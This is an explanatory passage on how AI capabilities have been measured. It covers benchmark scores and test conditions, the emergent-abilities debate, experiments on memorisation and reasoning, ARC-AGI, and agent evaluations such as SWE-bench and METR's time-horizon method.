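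Epoch AI later added a harder set of 50 problems, Tier 4, each meant as a short research project. It expected that some might stay "unsolved by AI for decades". A Google system solved 23 of the 48 that are not public, according to *AI co-mathematician* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

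### Scores and test conditions

The table gives leading results from 2020 to the end of 2024, with the conditions under which models achieved them.

| Benchmark | Date | Model | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | UnifiedQA | 48.9% | Further training on other question sets |
| MMLU | March 2022 | Chinchilla | 67.6% | Five examples in the prompt |
| MMLU | March 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.4% | Five examples in the prompt |
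| MMLU | September 2024 | o1 | 92.3% | Long written reasoning |
| MATH | March 2021 | GPT-2 | 6.9% | Further training on mathematics |
| MATH | June 2022 | Minerva | 50.3% | Most common of 64 answers |
| MATH | Mid-2023 | GPT-4, with further training | 69.6% | Most common of many answers |
| MATH | September 2024 | o1 | 94.8% | One answer, long written reasoning |
| HumanEval | July 2021 | Codex | 28.8% | One attempt |
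| HumanEval | March 2023 | GPT-4 | 67.0% | One attempt |
| HumanEval | October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.7% | One attempt |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | GPT-4 | 39% | Examples with written reasoning |
| GPQA Diamond | September 2024 | o1 | 78% | Most common of 64 answers |
| GPQA Diamond | December 2024 | o3 | 87.7% | Not yet public |
| FrontierMath | November 2024 | All public models | Under 2% | |
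| FrontierMath | December 2024 | o3 | 25.2% | Not yet public, very high test-time compute |

Test conditions can affect scores as much as the model does. On MATH, scores based on single answers show progress more clearly than scores based on voting among several answers. With single answers, Minerva scored 33.6% in 2022, GPT-4o scored 60.3% in May 2024, and o1 scored 94.8% four months later. *openai GPT o1* (2024), a summary of OpenAI's announcement, lists the last two figures.

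On HumanEval, some results count a problem as solved if any of k attempts passes the tests, a measure called pass@k. Chen and colleagues estimated it by generating n programs for each problem, of which c pass:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, so the fraction is the chance that all k chosen programs fail. If 10 out of 200 programs pass, a single attempt succeeds 5% of the time, but at least one of 100 attempts succeeds 99.9% of the time. This is how Codex's score rose from 28.8% with one attempt to 70.2% with 100. A programmer benefits only if she has tests to identify the working program. A version of Codex with extra training scored 77.5% when any of its 100 attempts could count, but 44.5% when the attempt it assigned the highest probability was chosen without tests.

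Tools also change what a test measures. In August 2023, researchers reported 84.3% on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. The designers of MATH had intended it for solvers without a calculator, because a program can try a thousand possibilities instead of reasoning out the answer. The 84.3% is therefore not directly comparable with the 69.6% in the table.

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, using a version that did a great deal of computation per problem. The version that customers received in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. The earlier figure may have been correct, but it was for a version that customers could not use. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that the best result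 in Epoch AI's tests by September 2025 was GPT-5's 24.83%, so public models took about nine months to roughly match OpenAI's announced score. About a quarter of the original problems were at the level of undergraduate or olympiad mathematics, so a score of 25% was weak evidence of research ability.

OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath, but its funding became public only on the day it announced o3. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI owned 300 of the questions and could see the solutions to all but 50. *Thinking Machines* (2025) records a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on them. Outsiders could not check this, but Google's later Tier 4 result makes a leak an unlikely explanation for the general rise in scores, because Epoch AI entered those problems into Google's system itself and the system's developers never saw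 them.

### Minerva's jump on MATH

The most surprising entry in the table is the rise on MATH from 6.9% to 50.3% in 15 months. Hendrycks and colleagues had expected much slower progress. They found that enlarging GPT-2 from 0.1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters raised its accuracy from 5.4% to 6.9%, or about 1.3 points per tenfold increase in size. At that rate, a score of 40% would take about 26 more tenfold increases, or roughly 10³⁵ parameters. They called this impractical and concluded that large gains would probably need new algorithms. Minerva passed 50% with 540 billion parameters. Professional forecasters' predictions were also far too low.

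Most of the gain came from further training on mathematical text. PaLM solved 8.8% of the problems before this training and 33.6% after it. Lewkowycz and colleagues assembled 17.5 billion tokens of web pages and 21 billion tokens of scientific papers, keeping the formulas that programs often strip out when preparing web pages for training. Even the smallest Minerva, with 8 billion parameters, solved 14.1%, more than the original PaLM, which was over 60 times its size. The extrapolation to 10³⁵ parameters had held the training data and methods fixed.

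The rest of the gain came from voting, and most of that came from the first few dozen answers. Using hundreds of answers instead of 64 added little.

The figures don't isolate the effect of written reasoning, because all the prompts asked for worked solutions, but written reasoning was probably necessary. In 2021, the much weaker models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested did worse when they wrote out steps before answering, apparently because they couldn't use their own steps. By 2022, the largest models could use the steps they wrote.

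The jump would mean little if Minerva had memorised the test, so Lewkowycz and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation. They searched the training web pages for 100 problems that a mid-sized version had solved with high agreement among its sampled answers, and found none of them. They also changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems and saw no clear drop in accuracy. The samples were small, but the results suggest that memorised answers were not the main cause of the jump.

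### The debate over emergent abilities

Minerva had new training data and a new way of answering, but other jumps appeared when developers did little more than make models bigger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of short arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then improved sharply. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 30 to 50 times as many did far better.

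A third example was a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model scored at chance, and its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause. PaLM, which had a similar design but used about eight times the training compute, scored better than chance. Wei and colleagues listed 137 emergent abilities in all and warned that further scaling might produce other, unforeseen ones.

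In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the suddenness came mostly from the way researchers marked the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a mark only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

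| Accuracy per token | Share of ten-token answers fully right |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

The model halves its errors per token when its per-token accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.90, and halves them again when it rises from 0.90 to 0.95. This improvement is steady, but the score rises from 11% to 60%. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.60 would probably get zero on a test of 100 questions and seem to lack the ability completely. Real tokens aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged, but the calculation gives a curve of roughly the right shape.

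They then tested the idea on GPT-3 models. When they counted wrong digits in multiplication and addition problems instead of wrong answers, most of the sudden rise disappeared. With more test problems, even the small models gave some fully correct answers. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both of which mark an answer as either right or wrong.

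Counting wrong digits can hide the size of an error. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) points out that if the correct answer to a sum is 9724, a model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. The paper also notes that a few tasks, such as translation from French to English, show jumps even when the scoring gives partial credit.

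MMLU provides stronger evidence against a pure marking effect because each answer is a single letter, so errors cannot build up over many tokens. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports on more than 30 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, trained on the same text. Whatever their size, the models scored no better than chance on MMLU until their loss fell to about 2.2, then improved gradually. The probability they assigned to the correct option also stayed at chance until that point. Scores on school word problems and two Chinese tests began to improve at about the same loss. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to that training text, but the results show that an ability can have a definite starting point under more than one scoring method.

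Luck in training can also make a gradual change look like a jump. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained 200 to 250 small models at each size, differing only in their random starting values. Near the critical size, some runs learned the task and others failed. The share that succeeded rose smoothly with size, so a laboratory that trains only one model at each size may see a sudden leap. Berti and colleagues also cite an analysis of several thousand public models that found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. That analysis doesn't rule out thresholds, because combining models of different designs could hide thresholds that fall at a different size for each design.

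Schaeffer and colleagues explain many of the published cases, especially in arithmetic, but MMLU needs another explanation. In either case, the effect on users can be sudden, because a program that gets 80% of the digits right in a long sum is useless, while one that gets 99.9% right works as a calculator.

### Forecasting from scores

A score near zero is poor evidence about future progress. Two models that both score 0% on hard problems may be very different distances from solving them, because all-or-nothing marking gives no credit for partial progress. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends using a continuous measure where one exists, separating easy questions from hard ones, and looking inside the model for changes that come before a jump in scores.

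OpenAI similarly predicted GPT-4's results on part of HumanEval before it finished training the model. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, it extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, using the average logarithm of the success rate on each problem instead of the share of problems solved. On that scale, a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%, so early progress is visible. The method requires many attempts at each problem, and it works only for problems that the small models sometimes solve.

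The prediction also assumed that training methods would stay much the same. They changed for MATH, and the trend in model size did not capture the effect of better data and voting. Two years later, reinforcement learning on written reasoning raised single-answer scores by another 34 points between GPT-4o and o1. Forecasters therefore have to allow for new methods as well as larger models, and they cannot predict from past scores alone when a new method will arrive. Their range for a benchmark with low scores should be wide, with a real chance of a very high result.

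### Saturation and faulty questions

Near the top of the scale, large improvements produce small changes in the score. Thompson (2024), in *The Memo*, compared o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the day OpenAI announced o1. On MMLU, o1 scored 92.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 88.7%, a difference of 3.6 points. On GPQA, they scored 78.3% and 67.2%, a difference of 11.1 points. Yet o1 made about a third fewer errors on both tests. Someone who looked only at the MMLU scores could have concluded that progress was slowing.

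Some of the remaining errors are also due to flawed test questions. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh and elsewhere rechecked MMLU questions by hand in 2024 and estimated that about 6.5% contain a fault, such as a wrong official answer or two defensible options. A model with perfect knowledge would lose marks on many of these, so o1's 92.3% may have been close to the highest score possible through knowledge alone. A score well above that could be a bad sign, because a model can match a wrong official answer only by luck or by having seen it before.

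Scores on small tests have more random error. For a model that scores 87.7% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the 95% margin of error is about 5 points either way, and for one that scores 93.7% on HumanEval it is about 4. A two-point lead on either test is no reason to prefer one model to another. MMLU has over 14,000 test questions and a margin of about half a point, so its faulty questions affect scores more than chance does.

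A high score on a sound test is still good evidence that a model can answer new questions of the same kind, if the test's questions were not in its training data. It is weaker evidence of good reasoning, because the marking program checks only the final answer. Lewkowycz and colleagues read a sample of the mid-sized Minerva model's solutions with correct final answers and found faulty reasoning in about 8% of them, and in 30% for the hardest problems. HumanEval has a similar weakness, since a program can pass seven or eight tests and still fail on an input the tests don't cover.

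Comparisons with people also need care. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that o1 had exceeded the accuracy of people with doctorates on GPQA, but its accuracy varied widely by subject. The preview version scored about 90% in physics and 60% in chemistry, according to *openai GPT o1*, so there was less reason to think that it had overtaken chemists than physicists. The questions also came with all the necessary information and four possible answers, whereas working scientists usually have to decide what to ask and how to find out.

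## Experiments designed to expose weak reasoning

A language model can score well on a benchmark without reasoning if its training data contained the questions (a problem called contamination) or problems so similar that it can copy their solutions with small changes. Sceptics argued that most of the progress up to 2024 came from matching memorised patterns rather than reasoning. To test this, researchers built problems on which memory would be of little use.

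### Newly written school problems

The school word problems in GSM8K have been on the web since 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compared language models' scores on them with their scores on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems. People wrote the new problems for the data company Scale AI without help from any language model, and the company kept them private. In one, Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each and wants to know what share price would give a $24 profit (the answer is $44).

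The comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally hard. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two models trained on data from before GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

The most affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Microsoft's small Phi models and most models from the French company Mistral did consistently worse on the new problems, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, which suggests that some had partly memorised it. But even Phi-2, which dropped 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems, which it could not have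 memorised.

### Altered names, numbers and irrelevant clauses

GSM1k could not rule out a subtler kind of memorisation, in which a model knows the usual types of school problem and fills in the numbers. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a study from Apple, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. It also included harder versions with extra conditions, and a set in which each problem had one added clause that should not affect the answer.

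In one test problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two added conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
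| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names in a problem had little effect on the models' accuracy, while changing the numbers had more. When a problem included an irrelevant clause, showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem without the clause usually didn't help it ignore the clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not reason logically and instead tried to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data.

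The part of the argument based on new names and numbers is weak. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov pointed out in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) that a score on only 100 original problems has a wide margin of error. By their calculation, only 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on the altered problems, and one did better. The new numbers were also often larger, so some of the extra mistakes could be slips in arithmetic. For example, one original problem involved 62 toys, but its template allowed only totals between 100 and 500.

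Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that someone who understands a problem should solve every version of it, so their critics were wrong to treat each answer as a weighted coin toss. They accepted that their results would not be statistically significant under the critics' assumptions. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) later retested 20 of the models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* and found a significant change in 8. Larger numbers in the problems accounted for the change in half of those models.

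The result with irrelevant clauses is harder to dismiss, because every model did significantly worse when they were added. Apple did not release those questions, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 945 similar clauses. On all 945, scores fell about as much as in Apple's experiment. GPT-5.5 then classified only 117 of the clauses as truly irrelevant. On those, the scores of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell by at most 2 points, which could be chance. GPT-4o was the same version that Apple had tested, so its improvement on these questions came from clearer wording, not a better model.

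This filter may have made the test too easy, since a clause that misleads one language model could easily mislead the model checking it. Ambiguity doesn't excuse the kiwi answer, because small kiwis still count. Some of the failures Apple reported were probably reasonable readings of odd questions, and others were real mistakes.

### The reversal curse

Another experiment tested whether models that learn a fact in one order can recall it in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented statements such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". When the statements put the description first, as this one does, the model could supply the right name from the description 96.7% of the time. When they put the name first, it almost never could, and it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. Larger versions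 of GPT-3 did no better, and rewording each fact 30 times did not help.

A similar gap appeared with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. It correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The test with real facts is less conclusive, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data.

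Pre-training probably explains this failure. When a model reads "A is B", training adjusts it to predict B after A, but that step does not reward it for predicting A after B. The model can easily reverse the statement when it is in the prompt, so the failure reflects how the model stores facts more than whether it can draw conclusions from them.

Other training methods reduce the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model trained to fill gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Meta's Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their recall of reversed facts. A model trained only to predict the next token should still have trouble with obscure facts that appear in its training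 data in only one order. Users may rarely notice, because well-known facts appear on the web in both orders and a model with a search tool can look up the rest.

### Problems with many steps

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could combine steps they could do separately, using multiplication, logic puzzles and a number-selection problem. Multiplying two long numbers, for example, requires many simple operations in the right order. GPT-4 multiplied pairs of three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, and its accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers grew.

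Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect at problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones. Training it on written steps did not fix this. The model also did better on problems whose partial calculations had appeared more often in its training data, as would be expected if it were matching patterns. In one group of correct answers, 82% had at least one error in the steps leading to them.

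They also offered a mathematical reason to expect failure on long problems. Suppose a model makes a mistake at any step with probability ε, and returns from a wrong path to the right one with probability c. If s(n) is the chance that its work is correct after n steps, then

s(n) ≤ (1 − ε) × s(n−1) + c × (1 − s(n−1))

If a model makes an error at each step with probability ε and recovers from an earlier error with probability c, its accuracy over many steps approaches c / (c + ε). With a 1% error rate and no recovery, the chance of being right after 100 steps is 37%, and it keeps falling. Dziri and colleagues assumed that recovery would be rare, because continuing a text does not in itself lead a model to go back and correct earlier steps.

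Reasoning models such as o1 weaken that assumption, since OpenAI trained o1 to notice mistakes and try again. If c rises to 20% while the error rate stays at 1%, the limit is about 95%, however long the problem is. The formula is still valid, but it no longer implies that models can't solve long problems.

Later experiments with small models separate two parts of the original finding. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025), models trained on a suitable format of written steps multiplied numbers of 8 to 16 digits with over 99.8% accuracy, so the transformer design does not prevent long multiplication. In *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (2024), a small model trained without written steps did not extend its method to longer numbers, scoring 99% on three-digit multiplication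 and 0% on four-digit multiplication.

### Planning with disguised blocks

*PlanBench* (2022) is a set of planning tests from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. It includes Blocksworld, a classic exercise in which a robot hand moves one block at a time until the stacks match a stated goal. Kambhampati argued that language models retrieve approximate matches from their training data and cannot really plan. To test this, the group also wrote a disguised version of Blocksworld with the same rules but unrelated words, such as "attack" for picking up a block. A solver that used only the rules would do equally well on both versions.

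Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, gave both versions to ten standard models and then to o1-preview:

| Problems | Best standard model | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| Disguised with unrelated words | 4.3% | 52.8% |
| Disguised with random strings | About 0% | 37.3% |
| Ordinary, needing at least 20 moves | Not reported | 23.6% |
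| Impossible goals recognised as impossible | About 0% | 27% |

The standard models' results strongly support Kambhampati's view, because the models almost always failed once the wording was disguised, even though the logic was unchanged. GPT-4 scored only 10% even when the prompt explained how to translate the disguised words back. o1-preview also depended on familiar wording, but much less. Valmeekam and colleagues called the advance a "quantum improvement" and suggested that o1 was an approximate reasoner, not just an approximate retriever.

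Fast Downward, a conventional planning program used for comparison, solved every problem in about a quarter of a second each, with a guarantee of correctness. o1-preview took 40 seconds on an ordinary problem and cost about 42 cents each time.

Newer models can mostly solve the disguised problems. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% without outside help on four PlanBench sets, including disguised Blocksworld, while GPT-5-mini averaged 77%. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro usually found plans close to the shortest possible and still did well when the problem was disguised. A language model still can't guarantee that its plan is correct, which matters where one bad plan could cause serious damage.

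### Apple's puzzles for reasoning models

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Apple researchers (Shojaee et al., 2025), extended the argument to reasoning models. The researchers used puzzles of adjustable size, including Blocksworld, a river-crossing puzzle and the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Standard versions of the same models did as well as the reasoning models or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both scored zero on the hardest. The researchers saw this collapse as a fundamental limit that written reasoning only postponed.

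A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), appeared within days and credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. It objected that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the marking program had counted models as failing for not solving impossible puzzles. That objection is decisive for those puzzles. The reply also argued that some answers were too long for the models to write out, and that the length of a solution is a poor measure of its difficulty.

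Longer solutions give a model more chances to make a mistake. The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks, or 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. A model that makes an average of one mistake in a thousand moves would solve ten disks about 36% of the time and fifteen almost never, though the rule is the same. Output limits don't explain every failure, because some models had already failed by ten disks, and a thousand moves fit within what they could write. Models could also write a short program to solve the puzzle, which suggests that their difficulty was in carrying out the method reliably, move by move. This weakness matters to someone who needs a long, exact answer from a model without tools, but it is poor evidence that the reasoning was an illusion.

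### ARC-AGI

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected more generally to judging intelligence by test scores. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task reveals little about intelligence by itself, because developers can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A chess program can beat every human player yet be unable to learn draughts. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets.

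The test now called ARC-AGI-1 puts this definition into practice. Chollet designed 1,000 puzzles by hand, each with its own rule. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then apply the same change to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every enclosed space with yellow. As *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) explains, the puzzles require no language or school learning, only basic ideas such as objects, numbers and positions. Chollet kept some of them secret to prevent contamination.

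Scaling up language models barely helped at first. GPT-3 scored 0% on the ARC puzzles, and GPT-4o scored 5% four years later. The winner of a 2020 competition reached about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The best entry in 2024 scored 53.5% using test-time training, which briefly trains a model on a puzzle's own examples before it answers. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the organisers' report, describes this as one of the competition's main advances.

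OpenAI's o3 overtook all of these in December 2024. Its best score, 87.5%, passed the 85% needed for the competition's grand prize, but o3 did not qualify because entries had to run offline on limited hardware. Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to unfamiliar tasks, but noted that it still failed some very easy ones. Cost matters under his definition of intelligence, and the run that scored 87.5% cost about 900 times as much per puzzle as paying a person to solve it.

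A correct grid also doesn't prove that the model found the intended rule. If the rule is to keep the largest object, a model might get the right answer by keeping the most common colour. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) therefore examined the rules that models and people gave for related puzzles, as well as their answers.

ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of the same kind of puzzles, appeared in March 2025. Its designers tested the puzzles on people, mostly in San Diego (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025), and kept those that at least two people had solved. The public version of o3 scored under 3%. The winner of that year's competition reached 24% with a model of only 4 billion parameters. In February 2026, Google announced a score of 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think.

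ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026. It replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions, so players must discover the rules and the goal by exploring. People could complete all of the games, while the leading models of the time scored below 1%. Those models are several releases older than the best ones of December 2026. Designers make each new version hard for current models, so a low score at launch doesn't show how long the test will stay hard.

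### From failed questions to claims about reasoning

Failing when the question changes does not prove that a model cannot reason, though sceptics often drew that conclusion. People who can reason fail in the same way. In a 1982 experiment, the psychologists Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students which cards to turn over to check a rule. Nearly three quarters succeeded when the rule was about the legal drinking age, but none did when it was about letters and numbers, although the logic was the same.

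A more informative measure is how much of a model's performance remains when a problem is changed but stays equally hard. GPT-4 lost almost all of its performance on Blocksworld when the problems were disguised, so the claim that it could not plan in unfamiliar terms was well supported. GPT-4o, however, did almost as well on school problems after the numbers were changed. Both models came before o1, so a single verdict on whether "language models" reason would have been wrong about one of them.

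These results also show how hard it is to predict which failures will last. Berglund and colleagues had good reason to think that larger models alone would not fix the reversal curse, because their results were flat across model sizes. But scores on disguised Blocksworld had also stayed near zero through several generations of models, until o1-preview solved half of the problems. A flat trend is evidence that more of the same training will not help, but it doesn't show much about how a different kind of training would work.

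## Software repair and long tasks done by AI agents

People who use AI at work often want more than a short answer. They may want it to repair a program, which means finding the right file among hundreds, changing it and making sure nothing else breaks. From late 2023, researchers increasingly tested models on whole jobs like this. In these tests, the model acts as an agent inside another program, called the scaffold. The scaffold sends the model a task, the model replies with a command, such as one to open a file, and the scaffold runs the command and returns the result. This repeats until the model submits its work or uses up its budget. A program then usually checks the work.

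### Repairing real software

*SWE-bench* (2023) contains 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each test has four steps:

1. The model receives a real bug report or request, along with the project's code as it stood before the developers dealt with it.
2. The model edits the code, sometimes in several files.
3. A program runs tests that the model has not seen. Some of them failed on the old code and passed after the developers' own repair. Others passed all along, and must still pass.
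4. The model gets credit only if the edited code passes all of these tests.

The best model in October 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems in SWE-bench. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) explains that some of the problems were unfair because the bug report was vague or the tests required details that the report did not mention. In August 2024, OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that programmers had checked. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of these, the revised Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49.0% in October, and o3 solved 71.7% in December.

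The rise from 2% to 71.7% exaggerates how much the models improved, because the two scores are from different problem sets. GPT-4o scored about 16% on the full set, less than half its score on Verified. Scaffolds also improved between the two scores. Claude 2 was given a selection of files and wrote its edits in one reply, while later agents could search the project and run the code. Most of the Verified repairs would take a programmer less than an hour, and the developers' solutions are public, so some may have been in the models' training data. Even so, scores on the same 500 Verified problems rose from 33.2% to 71.7% in four months.

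### Desktop tasks, hacking contests and machine-learning research

OSWorld tests whether an agent can use an ordinary computer. It has 369 tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting, which the agent carries out by looking at the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. A program then inspects the state of the computer to check whether the agent completed the task. People completed about 72% of the tasks. The best agent completed 12% when the test appeared in April 2024 and 24.5% by the end of the year.

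Cybench consists of 40 tasks from hacking competitions. The agent has to break into a deliberately flawed system, or crack a weak code, to find a hidden piece of text. The fastest human teams took between two minutes and almost 25 hours, depending on the task. In December 2024 the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, two government testing bodies, reported that o1 had solved 45% of the tasks, compared with 35% for the best other model they tested.

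The evaluation group METR designed RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research problems. In one, the agent must make a training program run faster without changing what it does. In another, it must use small training runs to predict the best settings for a much larger one. The starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1. By the end of 2024, the best agents averaged about 0.61. When METR gave agents and human experts equal time, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts with two hours, but the experts were slightly ahead with eight hours and scored twice as high as the agents with 32.

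### How METR measures a time horizon

A score of 45% on Cybench cannot be compared directly with 24.5% on OSWorld. No single test was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) puts very different tasks on one scale by measuring how long each takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%.

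The METR team used 170 tasks from three collections. Sixty-six take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files probably contains a password. Another 97 take between 1 minute and 30 hours and include writing a program to convert data from one format to another (56 minutes). The remaining seven come from RE-Bench and count as eight hours each.

METR timed the tasks using more than 800 attempts by people, totalling 2,529 hours. Most of the longer attempts came from contractors with about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who earned bonuses for succeeding and for being fast. METR averaged the successful times using the geometric mean. It had to rely on its researchers' estimates for 21 tasks.

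Each model then attempted each task about eight times. METR fitted a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × log₂(h/t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's 50% horizon, and s is how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is 50%.

If a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6, each doubling of task length multiplies its odds of success by e^(−0.6), or about 0.55. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the model's probability of success is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)), or 77%.

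| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

This model's 80% horizon is about 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Its 99% horizon would be 18 seconds. A successor with a 50% horizon of two hours and the same slope would have a 35% chance of completing a four-hour task, compared with 23% for this model.

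METR plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. It doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate. Kwa and colleagues calculated that, if the trend continued, models would reach a horizon of one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

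In a sample of failed runs, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its 31 failures, while o1 did so in 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up or submitting its work too early, though the tasks o1 failed were harder than the ones GPT-4 failed.

### What a horizon means

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time people need for a task, not the time the agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

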